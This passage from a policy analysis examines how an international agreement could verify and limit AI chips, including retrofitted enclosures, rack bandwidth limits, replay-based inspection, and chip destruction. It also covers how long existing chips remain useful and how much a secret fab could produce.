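The sealed enclosure that Petrie and colleagues designed for new chips could also be fitted around some existing ones. *Part III* of the same project (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a census of existing chips, followed by a recall in which "some fraction" would "hopefully" get the new hardware. This would enforce the joint keys more securely than a firmware update could, because the keys would be in the added guarantee processor, which controls everything that enters or leaves the chip. The old chip's maker therefore could not remove the restriction by signing new firmware.

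Both governments would have to trust the added hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could design and build the enclosures for the other bloc's chips, since each would want its rival's chips to be hard to tamper with. They reject this arrangement for the guarantee processor because whoever built it could hide a flaw that shut down the other side's chips. Each device could instead have two processors, one from each bloc, and lock if their outputs differed. Duplicate parts might raise the extra cost from perhaps 5% of the chip's price to 10%, but they think the scheme could still be viable.

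Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices to look for sabotage. If they tested one in every 1,000, and a saboteur had slipped in 1,000 bad devices, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one bad device.

The physical work would probably be a bigger obstacle than the price of parts. Technicians would have to take each chip out of service, refit it, test it and put it back. At 10,000 chips a day, refitting 14 million would take almost four years. It would make sense to start with the newest chips in the largest clusters, because those have the most useful life left. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that retrofitting could take only one to two years if the parties were already tracking the chips. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence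 Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work towards AI that far surpasses humans.

Inspectors would still need to check randomly chosen refitted chips for damage, because Aarne and Petrie do not expect the first enclosures to withstand an owner with unlimited time alone with the device. The inspectors would need a register of who holds each chip, and could use cameras and a log of every time a device lost power. Aarne and Petrie would leave out consumer graphics cards, because recalling them would be impractical and data centre inspectors and intelligence agencies would probably notice a government or large company using them in bulk.

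### Limiting the traffic between racks

Inspectors can also control the cables around the chips instead of the chips themselves. AI chips sit in racks, cabinets that may each hold dozens of them. When many racks train one model together, they must constantly share the changes to the model that each has calculated. Running a finished model, known as inference, needs much less communication between racks, because one rack can receive a question and return an answer without involving the others. Limiting the traffic in and out of each rack would therefore slow training far more than inference.

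Suppose that inspectors remove the fast network that links the racks and limit the remaining connection to 10 megabytes per second. A rack that answers text questions typically sends and receives a few megabytes per second, by rough estimates, so it could carry on. Now suppose that somebody tries to train a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. At one byte per parameter, one full update is 10<sup>12</sup> bytes, and sending it would take

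10<sup>12</sup> bytes ÷ 10<sup>7</sup> bytes per second = 10<sup>5</sup> seconds ≈ 28 hours.

In ordinary training, racks exchange updates after every step, which may take only about ten seconds.

But racks can train with much less communication if they work alone for many steps and then send a compressed summary of what changed. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, was trained with updates shared once every 30 steps and compressed by a factor of 146, compared with the usual four bytes per parameter. With the same method, each update of a trillion-parameter model would be about 27 gigabytes and take 46 minutes to send. Thirty steps of ten seconds each take five minutes, so the limit would make training about ten times slower, rather than thousands of times slower.

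The estimate is uncertain in both directions. Covenant-72B used only about 20 separate groups of chips, whereas a large data centre would need thousands. The method may work less well at that scale, but researchers are still improving it. Scher and colleagues would ban research on training methods designed to work outside monitored facilities, partly to keep limits like these effective.

Periodically wiping each rack's memory would strengthen the limit, because a rack working alone could no longer build up progress over days. To prove that a rack has kept nothing in memory, inspectors fill the memory with random data and then ask for randomly chosen pieces of it by a deadline. An operator who had kept other data there could not answer in time.

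Wiping is currently too slow. In an early test by Amodo Design, an engineering firm that works on AI verification, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. If inspectors wiped a rack every day, it would have no time left for computing. Most of the delay comes from solid-state drives, and moving them out of the racks might cut the time to less than an hour.

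Bandwidth limits reveal no secrets and require no new chips, but they interfere with some legitimate services, such as video generation, which sends far more data than text generation. They also don't stop an operator from using monitored racks to produce training data for hidden ones, since that looks like ordinary inference.

### Recording and replaying the work

To find out what the chips are doing, inspectors would have to check the computations themselves. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) sketches a way to do this on existing hardware without showing the inspectors the data. The design is a working draft, published to invite criticism. It assumes two hostile states with the best hackers in the world, neither of which will trust any chip the other has made. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics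 that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot at a data centre in Ohio, and China is the inspecting side. The question enters a pod of a few hundred accelerators through the one connection the rules allow, and the model's answer leaves by the same cable. On the way, a piece of fused glass splits the light in the cable and sends a copy to a network tap. The tap cuts the data stream into chunks and computes a digital fingerprint of each one. It cannot be reprogrammed, and it does not distinguish the question from the file transfers and maintenance traffic around it.

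The tap sends only the fingerprints to both governments. The American operator recomputes the fingerprints from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap has leaked nothing. Another device converts the outgoing light to an electrical signal and back, which removes any message hidden in the light. The operator stores the original traffic, or what it needs to reproduce it, and logs which fingerprints belong to which request.

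Later, the Chinese inspectors choose fingerprints at random, and the one for this question is among them. They send their choice through a one-way link to an isolated room inside the data centre. The operator must then supply the original traffic and the details needed to repeat the calculation, including the exact model, the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests the chips were handling at once.

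The room contains three small groups of computers, one trusted by the United States, one by China, and one by a third party. Each group checks that the traffic matches the fingerprints and reruns the model to see whether it gives the same answer. It then checks whether the model was on the approved list and the use was allowed. If all three groups agree, only a short verdict leaves the room, and the inspectors never see the question or the answer.

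The operator fails the check outright if it cannot produce traffic that matches the fingerprint. If the repeated calculation gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the work, or something may have broken. If the three groups disagree, nothing leaves the room and the two sides investigate.

Random sampling keeps the cost down. If 0.1% of requests break the rules, the chance that 3,000 random checks will catch at least one is

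1 − 0.999<sup>3000</sup> ≈ 95%.

The result doesn't depend on the total number of requests, so a large data centre needs no more checks than a small one. But the amount of cheating that could go undetected grows with size. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 accelerators handles 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1% would be 17 million requests, or the full-time work of about 200 accelerators if the requests were of average size.

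Cankaya's targets are for the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to deploy. Network taps are ordinary products, and the Frankfurt stock exchange's operator uses 60 such devices to record its traffic. But nobody has built a hardwired version of the filter that would remove hidden messages from the pod's traffic, and engineers have not shown that they can reliably split the fastest optical links inside data centres. The cost is also hard to estimate because nobody has published what traffic flows in and out of an AI data centre.

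Training is harder to monitor than inference. The chips in a training run exchange huge amounts of data, so inspectors would have to either draw the perimeter around the whole cluster or sample its internal links. Runs spread over several data centres would be even harder to monitor. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until monitoring for training is ready. That leaves a large gap in an agreement that limits training runs.

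One commenter on the draft objected that exact replay would force companies to freeze or rebuild much of their software, which would drive serious work onto unmonitored chips. Cankaya, who had tested this, replied that most inference software already gives identical results under identical conditions. The AI developer Thinking Machines runs training repeatably, which reportedly makes it about 5% slower. The commenter accepted the point for inference but not for training.

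False alarms are a more serious problem. Checking a model against an approved list is simple, but AI systems would have to judge whether a request had a forbidden purpose, and they make mistakes. If they raised many false alarms, inspectors would learn to dismiss alarms and could miss real cheating. Cankaya wants the parties to measure the error rate in advance and agree on how to investigate an alarm, but has not worked out the procedure.

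The isolated room could also leak. At one kilobit per second, it would take about 250 years to smuggle out a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, but a valuable idea about how to train a model might fit in a few sentences and take only seconds. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs, could eventually replace the room. With current methods, one older Nvidia A100 chip needs 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model of 13 billion parameters. That may be fast enough, because only a sample of requests needs to be proved. In the example fleet, 100 accelerators could produce enough proofs in a day to show, with 95% confidence, that no more than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. However, the largest models are far bigger than 13 billion parameters, and the proofs cannot yet exactly reproduce the rounding errors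 of real AI chips.

All of this applies only to chips inside a monitored perimeter. Cankaya agrees that the system would fail if a government could build data centres that inspectors did not know about, and leaves that problem to others.

### Consolidation, shutdown and destruction

MIRI's draft treaty relies on physically controlling chips, because Scher and colleagues think the security features of current chips are too weak to rely on instead. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100e into declared facilities, and register each chip by type, location and, where available, serial number. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Smaller clusters might have to move into larger buildings, where their owners would use them remotely. Nobody could transfer a chip without 14 days' notice and approval from the treaty's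 technical body.

Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 to match their limits on training. Sixteen H100s, running at half their theoretical speed in 8-bit arithmetic, would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, where a training run would need approval, and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, where the treaty would ban it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few hobbyists. But it would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with around 10,000 H100e, are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites below 100 to be difficult to find.

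The 120-day deadline is tight. Locating large data centres might take only days or weeks, but countries might have to build new space for the chips they move. Scher and colleagues mention a staged version that starts with the largest sites, but warn that it would give governments more time to hide chips.

Inspectors at the declared sites could use cameras, power measurements, bandwidth limits and replay. If they still could not tell whether the chips were doing forbidden work, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Verifying that chips are off is much easier than verifying that they are doing only permitted work, because a working accelerator draws hundreds of watts and gives off as much heat. But a government that expelled the inspectors could restore the power and use the chips again, perhaps within days.

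Destroying a chip is the only option that permanently prevents its use in an overt breakout. Under the draft treaty, even broken chips would count as working ones until the technical body had supervised their destruction and issued a certificate. Otherwise an owner could report chips as scrap and keep them. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent, as its members declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them.

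But chips are useful in a way that nerve gas plants are not. At the 2025 price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, replacing 14 million H100e would cost more than $400 billion. Scher and colleagues accept that destroying all chips would delay a country's breakout, since it would first have to make new ones. They are not convinced that this is worth losing the benefits of existing AI, because they believe inspectors can track the chips and verify their use. If inspectors can't, the argument against destruction is much weaker. An agreement could require destroying only some of the chips, such as those that are costly to monitor or that their owners would give up for compensation.

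### Which options restore the joint keys

The table shows, for each option, whether the other government could stop an old chip remotely, as it could with joint keys, and what the owner would still have after expelling the inspectors.

| Option | Could the other government stop the chip remotely? | What the owner has after expelling inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks | No | A working chip |
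| Licensing firmware | Yes, by withholding licences | A chip that works until its licences run out, or longer if the maker signs firmware without the check |
| Refitted enclosure | Yes, by withholding renewals | A chip that stops at the next deadline, unless engineers defeat the enclosure |
| Bandwidth limits, taps and replay | No | A working chip, perhaps with cables to replace |
| Consolidation and verified shutdown | No | A working chip |
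| Destruction | There is no chip to stop | Nothing |

The enclosure would be almost as effective as joint keys. Licensing firmware would be too, but only for chips whose maker's key the owner's government cannot use, which are mainly Nvidia chips in China. Bandwidth limits, taps, consolidation and shutdown rely on inspection instead of keys. They could reveal a violation, but the other government would then have to respond by some other means, such as sanctions.

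Inspectors could start counting chips and sealing off buildings within months, while a recall would take years. An agreement made soon would therefore have to rely mainly on inspection for old chips and use joint keys for chips made later. This would hurt China more than the United States, because the United States has about seven times as much computing power in old chips as China does, and China could not stop those chips by refusing to sign.

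## How long shipped chips stay useful

The cheapest way to deal with old chips would be to wait for them to wear out. New chips would carry the joint keys, and each year fewer chips without them would still work. Whether this would succeed depends on how fast the old chips fail and what the remaining ones can still do.

### Accounting, commercial and physical life

A chip's accounting life is the period over which its owner spreads the cost on the books. A company that pays $30,000 for an H100 and chooses five years expenses $6,000 a year. Choosing six years would lower the annual expense to $5,000 without changing the chip itself.

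A chip's commercial life ends when its owner would earn more by putting a newer chip in the same space. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) says this typically happens after about three years for data-centre GPUs (graphics processors such as the H100), which is also when warranties tend to expire. But Microsoft, Google and Meta lengthened their hardware cycles from three years in 2020 to five or six years by 2023, according to *Oobleck* (Wilks, Li and Balkind, 2025).

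A chip's physical life lasts until it breaks beyond repair, which can be long after its commercial life ends. Nvidia's V100 cost $10,000 when it came out in 2018 and sold second-hand for about $60 in March 2026. Cao and colleagues bought 128 used V100s in 2024, installed them in servers made from other second-hand parts, and ran language models on them for a year.

A government with hidden chips cares mostly about how long they physically last. Every purchase risks exposure, so the government has to compare an old chip with having no chip, while a cloud company compares it with a new one.

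Old chips are expensive to run, though. On a language model with 70 billion parameters, Cao and colleagues' 128 V100s produced 1,512 tokens (word fragments) per second, while eight H100s produced 19,885, so one H100 did the work of about 210 V100s. On a model with 8 billion parameters, it did the work of only 17. The V100's peak arithmetic rate is about an eighth of the H100's, so a count in H100e would overstate what V100s can do, especially with large models. This is partly because a V100 has only 16 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for an H100. Electricity for each token of the larger model cost about 30 times as much on the V100s. The extra power use would also make a hidden site easier to find.

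### Interruptions and permanent failures

Most faults that interrupt large training runs leave the chip usable. The chips in a run depend on each other so closely that one brief fault can stop them all, so frequent interruptions can make chips seem more fragile than they are. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recounts that Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s. At that rate, Meta would lose about 17% of the chips in a year only if every interruption destroyed one.

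*Leto* (2026) classifies a failure as "hardware-operable" if training can resume on the same chips without a reset, repair or replacement. It cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training software resolved 73% of failures. Some of the other failures needed only a reset, so they were not permanent either.

The causes of interruptions also vary. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. Of all interruptions, GPU memory faults caused 23% and faulty GPU calculations caused 7%.

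The number of chips operators had to replace is the better measure of permanent losses. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) searched the logs of Delta, an AI system at the University of Illinois, for serious errors, such as those that can stop a user's job and require an engineer to step in. They merged repeated messages about the same fault. Delta's 448 A100s, the generation before the H100, had 14,821 such errors in 895 days, but staff replaced only four of the chips, or about 0.4% a year, all because they would no longer start.

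Delta's 608 H100s were newer, and the study followed them for only 146 days. Staff replaced two because of memory faults, or 0.8% a year. With so few replacements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%. The H100s may also wear out sooner than this short period suggests. Each had uncorrectable memory errors about three times as often as an A100. An H100 can replace a faulty row of memory with a spare one, but on eight occasions the spares had run out. Chips that train models around the clock might also fail more often than Delta's, because Delta is a university system whose chips are often idle. In an earlier version of the study, the A100s averaged about 51% utilisation and the H100s about 20%.

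Cao and colleagues found a similar GPU failure rate in much older chips when they ran the 128 second-hand V100s for a year. They logged 58 incidents and fixed 50 with resets. The other eight required new parts: five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU. One GPU in 128 is again 0.8% a year. However, they had tested the chips under heavy load beforehand and removed the weak ones, and someone with a limited hidden stock might not have enough chips to do the same.

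### The Titan supercomputer and the 30% rate

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, assumes a much higher loss rate, with the stock of computing hardware shrinking by around 30% a year. It cites *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020), which studied failures on a machine that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from 2012 to 2019. But *GATE*'s rate covers both physical wear and obsolescence. An obsolete chip is less competitive but still works, so the 30% rate exaggerates how fast a hidden stock would disappear.

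Titan's own records suggest a much lower failure rate. The machine had 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs at a time, and Ostrouchov and colleagues' data cover more than 100,000 GPU-years, counting replacements. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports 4,220 failures among the 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016. Few of the GPUs installed later failed, so dividing 4,220 failures by 100,000 GPU-years gives a rate of about 4% a year.

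The average includes a bad period. Titan had fewer failures than its operators expected for the first two and a half years, but then failures rose sharply. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, by Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, reports that the machine was losing 12 nodes a day at the peak, each with one GPU. At that rate, it would lose 23% of its nodes in a year. The cause was a manufacturing fault on the circuit board that held the GPU, not in the GPU itself. Min and colleagues link the failures to resistors on the board.

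The operators had replaced about 9,500 GPUs by July 2017, many of them before they failed, so nobody knows how long those would have lasted. Even if all 9,500 had failed, the average loss over the first four and a half years would have been only about 15% a year.

Blue Waters, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, had far fewer problems with the same model of GPU. It had 4,228 K20Xs, mostly from the same manufacturing batch as Titan's. Its operators replaced only 123 in eight years, or about 0.4% a year, as Bode, King and colleagues report in *Blue Waters System and Component Reliability*. Cooling may explain part of the difference. On Titan, GPUs near the top of a rack ran hotter and failed sooner, and Nvidia identified heat as the main contributor to failure. An improvised hidden site with poor cooling might therefore lose chips faster than a well-run data centre.

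### Repair, spare parts and storage

A hidden site would also have trouble getting repairs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's report of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, with many failures needing vendor repair. Without repairs, IBM would have lost 21–46% of the affected hardware in a year. Smugglers' customers can hardly send banned chips back to Nvidia, so IBM's experience is the best reason to expect high attrition in a hidden stock.

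But a failed server usually still contains working AI chips. In Cao and colleagues' cluster, seven of the eight parts that broke were ordinary processors and network cards, which a government could buy openly. Technicians can also move working parts from broken servers into others. Suppose a site has 1,000 servers with eight AI chips each, and 400 of the servers have one dead chip. If the work requires all eight chips in a server, the site has lost 40% of its capacity. Technicians could fill 950 servers with the 7,600 working chips, which would cut the loss to 5%.

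The two supercomputers show how operators can find spares for discontinued equipment. The supplier of Blue Waters no longer made that type of machine, so it delivered complete racks that other customers had retired. Nvidia had stopped making the K20X by the time Titan's failures began, but Titan still received thousands of replacements, some from existing stocks and some perhaps newly made. A government planning a hidden site could buy spares before the agreement took effect. Cao and colleagues kept 10% more GPUs than they needed.

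Stored chips avoid the heat that damaged Titan's GPUs, but they may still age. Use of Blue Waters' GPUs dropped sharply after 2019, while their failure rate stayed about the same. Bode and colleagues concluded that the failures were "simply age related rather than load related". Those GPUs were still in a running machine, so they are weak evidence about chips in storage. The owner of stored chips would have to protect them from moisture and static electricity, test some of them periodically, and keep compatible servers and software.

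### How many chips would survive

If a constant fraction of the chips fails each year, the number still working after t years is

N(t) = N<sub>0</sub> × e<sup>−λt</sup>

where N<sub>0</sub> is the original number, e is about 2.718, and λ (lambda) is the attrition rate. A λ of 0.1 means that nearly 10% of the remaining chips fail each year. At 0.3 the loss is about 26%, because the stock shrinks during the year and leaves fewer chips to fail.

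Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was 660,000 H100e. After five years at λ = 0.1, the number left would be

660,000 × e<sup>−0.1 × 5</sup> = 660,000 × 0.607 ≈ 400,000.

The table gives the results for a range of rates.

| Attrition rate (λ) | Basis for the rate | H100e left after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Slightly above the losses on Delta, Blue Waters and the used V100s | 628,000 |
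| 0.04 | Titan's average | 540,000 |
| 0.1 | A guess for a hidden site with poor cooling and few repairs | 400,000 |
| 0.3 | *GATE*'s rate, which includes obsolescence | 147,000 |

For a competent government, a rate between 0.01 and 0.1 seems most likely. The rate would reach 0.3 only if something like Titan's worst months continued for five years, or if the site could repair almost nothing.

The formula is least reliable over long periods. At λ = 0.01, half the chips would still be working after 69 years, which is implausible. Real equipment often fails at a low rate for years and then much faster as parts wear out. Many of Titan's failures came when the GPUs were about three and a half years old. If most of a hidden stock came from one faulty batch, its owner could lose much of it within months. A negotiator couldn't rely on such losses, however, because the other side would be unlikely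 to disclose them.

### Better algorithms on old chips

While the number of working chips falls, researchers keep finding ways to get more from each one. A better training method can reach the same result with fewer calculations on chips that are already installed. *GATE* assumes that software improvements raise the value of the whole existing stock, while hardware improvements benefit only those who buy new chips.

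Researchers call the combined measure effective compute, the amount of calculation adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. If algorithms improve at a rate g and nobody adds chips, the formula for the stock becomes

E(t) = N<sub>0</sub> × e<sup>(g − λ)t</sup>

so effective compute grows whenever g is greater than λ.

*GATE* cites three studies, from 2020, 2022 and 2024, which found that the computing power needed to train a model to a given benchmark score halves every 9 to 16 months, corresponding to a g of about 0.5 to 0.9. After five years, each surviving chip could do the work of 13 present-day chips at the slower rate, or about 100 at the faster one. The next table shows how many H100e, running the algorithms of the end of 2025, would match the whole surviving stock.

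| Attrition rate (λ) | Halving every 16 months | Halving every 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.4 million | 41 million |
| 0.3 | 2.0 million | 15 million |

Even in the worst case for the owner, an initial stock of 660,000 H100e would become three times as capable. At the slower rate of algorithmic progress, more than 40% of the chips would have to fail every year to cancel out the gains. Losses would be that high only at the upper end of IBM's failure range, and only if no failed hardware returned to service.

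These figures are more uncertain than the range suggests. The studies are at least two years old and measure progress on particular benchmarks in image recognition and language. *GATE* also treats algorithmic progress as a single number, although an improvement may help large training runs more than small ones. If so, a hidden stock would gain less than the table shows. Some new methods may need more memory or faster links than old chips have. Cao and colleagues had to write their own software to serve large models efficiently on V100s, because the standard programs split up the work in a way that suits newer chips. Progress must also slow eventually, as algorithms approach their theoretical limits.

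The owner would also need to know the new methods. If researchers publish them, a hidden site can use them too. Developers could keep them secret, but ideas are much easier to steal than chips. Scher and colleagues' proposed ban on some kinds of training research could lower g for everyone, but it would be hard to check whether the owner of a hidden stock was obeying it.

An agreement that limits training runs to a fixed number of FLOP has the same problem. If algorithms became 13 times as efficient in five years, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could then match one that uses 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capabilities at the same level.

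### A smaller share of a growing stock

As new chips are added to the world stock, the owner of old chips holds a smaller share of it. The 660,000 smuggled H100e were about 3% of the stock at the end of 2025. If the stock kept growing by a factor of 2.6 each year, it would reach 200 million H100e around the middle of 2028, and the smuggled chips would be 0.33% of it even if none had failed. If attrition left 400,000, their share would be 0.2%.

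Better algorithms do not change this share if everyone has them, because they multiply the value of new and old chips alike. The hidden stock can therefore become more capable even as its share shrinks. Its capability matters more if the danger begins at a fixed level, such as a model that can help design a biological weapon. A rival with a thousand times as many chips may reach that level first, but the hidden stock can still be used to reach it later. Its share matters more if the danger is that one country pulls ahead of the other, because a government with 0.2% of the world's chips is unlikely to win an open race.

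The agreement itself could weaken the effect of growth. If it stopped chip production when the world had 50 million H100e, the smuggled chips would remain at about 1.3% of the total for as long as smuggled and governed chips failed at the same rate. Limits on training would also keep governed chips from doing the forbidden work, so 200 million of them would not offset 400,000 ungoverned chips unless the governments used some of the governed chips for defence or suspended the limits after detecting a violation.

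### Whether an agreement could wait

Waiting would therefore do little about hidden chips. At an annual failure rate of λ = 0.1, it would take 23 years for 90% of them to fail, and better algorithms would make up for the losses long before then. Even at λ = 0.3, it would take almost eight years. A government that could make chips in secret could also replace the ones that failed. Waiting would help only against the danger of falling behind, and only while the lawful stock kept growing.

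Relying on normal replacement would work better for declared chips, because their owners have commercial reasons to replace them. If cloud companies kept to cycles of five or six years and every new chip had the joint keys, most of the roughly 14 million H100e in the United States at the end of 2025 could leave their data centres by about 2031 without a recall. But many of them would still work. Cao and colleagues expect each replacement cycle to put millions of used GPUs on the market, and their cluster of 128 V100s would have cost only about $22,000 to build in March 2026. Anyone planning a hidden site could buy such chips cheaply. An agreement that relied on normal replacement would therefore also need supervised destruction of the retired chips, as in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

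## Making AI chips in secret

If a hidden stock were as large as Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, it would hold 660,000 H100e. At an attrition rate of 0.1, its owner would need about 63,000 H100e of new chips in the first year to keep the stock level. At a rate of 0.01, the owner would need fewer than 7,000. Whether anybody could make that many unnoticed depends mostly on memory chips and on how closely inspectors watch known factories.

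### What it takes to make a chip

A fab prints many copies of a circuit on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across, and cuts the disc into rectangular pieces called dies. A lithography machine projects the circuit onto the wafer with ultraviolet light. The most advanced machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose very short wavelength lets them print very fine features. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines can print features fairly close to that size if the fab exposes each layer several times, but this is slower and costs more. Engineers name each generation of the manufacturing process after a length, such as 7 nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means more tightly packed transistors.

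The logic die, which does the calculations, also needs fast memory beside it. Most AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made by stacking memory dies and connecting them vertically. Outside China, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. A packaging plant then joins the logic dies and the HBM stacks on a base with thousands of tiny wires.

Besides the machines, the owner needs a chip design, purified silicon and chemicals, spare parts, and a steady supply of electricity and very clean water. A government that already has a working design, such as one of Huawei's Ascend chips, can reuse it. Finding staff is harder. *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that running a fab takes many engineers and technicians with tacit knowledge gained over years. To join a secret project, those people would have to leave jobs where colleagues would notice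 their absence.

### Three routes to undeclared chips

The owner of a wholly secret fab would have to hide the building, the machines and the staff, but no inspector would be inside to count the output.

A known fab already has the machines, the staff and a legitimate reason to use a lot of power. Its managers could run extra wafers, report good dies as defective, or print AI dies on wafers declared as phone chips. The last method is plausible at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, which makes both phone processors and Ascend AI chips for Huawei on similar processes. It can also be unclear where a fab ends. SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC buildings joined by a bridge and an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. US export controls restrict one building and treat the other as separate, although the two work as one fab. An inspector posted in only one building could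 miss much of the work.

Someone could also assemble chips from dies and memory set aside before the agreement. This needs a packaging plant but no lithography. The parts take up little space, and China is good at packaging because foreign companies have outsourced it to firms such as JCET and Tongfu for decades. The parts would eventually run out, so they could add to a hidden stock of chips for a few years but not sustain it.

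### How much a small fab could make

For the first two routes, the output is

H100e per month = wafers per month × dies per wafer × yield × share that survive packaging × H100e per die

as long as there is enough memory and packaging capacity. Yield is the fraction of dies that work.

Suppose a secret fab processes 1,000 wafers a month and copies Huawei's Ascend 950. According to Epoch AI, each 950 has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres and roughly half the performance of an H100, so each die provides about a quarter of an H100's performance (0.25 H100e). About 140 such dies fit on a wafer, excluding the incomplete ones at the edge.

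Yield falls steeply as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI works through an example in which 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres are good. With the same density of defects, the yield of a 400-square-millimetre die would be

0.7<sup>400/137</sup> ≈ 0.35.

This is only an estimate, but the same method gives 18% for the larger dies in Huawei's previous chip, the 910C. That is close to the 20% that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported for SMIC in 2025, as quoted in Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. For packaging, Shilov, in *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, quotes CSIS's finding that about 75% of 910Cs survived. The secret fab would therefore make

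1,000 × 140 × 0.35 × 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 9,200 H100e per month,

or about 110,000 a year. That would more than replace the losses of a 660,000 H100e stock, even at an attrition rate of 0.1.

But the fab would also need a lot of memory. The 950DT, the version of the 950 with HBM, uses four stacks, so the fab would need almost 1.2 million stacks a year to make about 220,000 finished chips. Epoch AI estimates that all the Chinese-made HBM available to Huawei in 2026 is enough for only about 240,000 chips. The owner of the secret fab would need to take nearly all of that supply, build a secret memory plant, or have a large stockpile of HBM.

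The table shows the fab's annual output in H100e at different yields and with different amounts of memory.

| Yield | Enough memory for every chip | 400,000 HBM stacks a year | 100,000 HBM stacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31,500 | 31,500 | 9,400 |
| 20% | 63,000 | 37,500 | 9,400 |
| 35% | 110,000 | 37,500 | 9,400 |
| 60% | 189,000 | 37,500 | 9,400 |

With 100,000 stacks of HBM, a sixfold improvement in yield would not increase the number of finished AI chips. Inspectors could therefore limit secret production by accounting for nearly all HBM, even if they had missed the fab.

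The owner could get around this limit by using slower memory. Another version of the Ascend 950, the 950PR, probably uses memory similar to that in phones and laptops, which is much easier to obtain. It calculates just as fast but moves data at 1.6 terabytes per second instead of 4. Huawei sells it for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt, which depends less on memory speed than writing the answer does. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, consider such memory unsuitable for large-scale inference or for leading language models trained with modern reinforcement learning. If a secret fab used this memory, its chips would count for as many H100e but would be worse at some of the work their owner would most want to do.

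### What China can make in late 2026

SMIC could supply far more dies than a small secret fab. Patel and colleagues' forecast, which they call conservative, put its capacity for 7 nm and better at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They expected Huawei's own fabs to add to this, and cited reports that those fabs could together outproduce SMIC. But SMIC has little spare capacity. It ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to James (2026), *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Fifteen Chinese AI chip companies are competing for its 7 nm-class wafers, according to the headline of Liang and Li (2026), *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*. Extra wafers for a secret project would have to displace other customers' orders.

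Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Half of them are 950PRs with the slower memory, and only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The rest depend on foreign HBM that was stockpiled or smuggled.

Estimates of even this openly acknowledged production differ widely. US officials thought Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, while Epoch AI puts the number at 800,000. Part of the gap may come from how each counted dies made abroad. But a fourfold difference for China's best-known chip company suggests that outside estimates could not reveal a modest amount of undeclared production.

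China's memory shortage is easing. The country's largest memory maker, CXMT, was starting about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis forecasts, which Epoch AI uses, put this at 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that CXMT has begun mass production on a new generation of its memory technology, and that Huawei has brought its Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters to early 2027.

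Diverting a fixed share of China's HBM would yield more secret chips as the supply grows. The Chinese HBM available to Huawei supports about 120,000 H100e of production in 2026, so diverting 5% of it would yield 6,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects the supply to support about a million H100e by 2028, when diverting 5% would yield 50,000. That would replace most of the first-year losses from the stock of 660,000 H100e at an attrition rate of 0.1.

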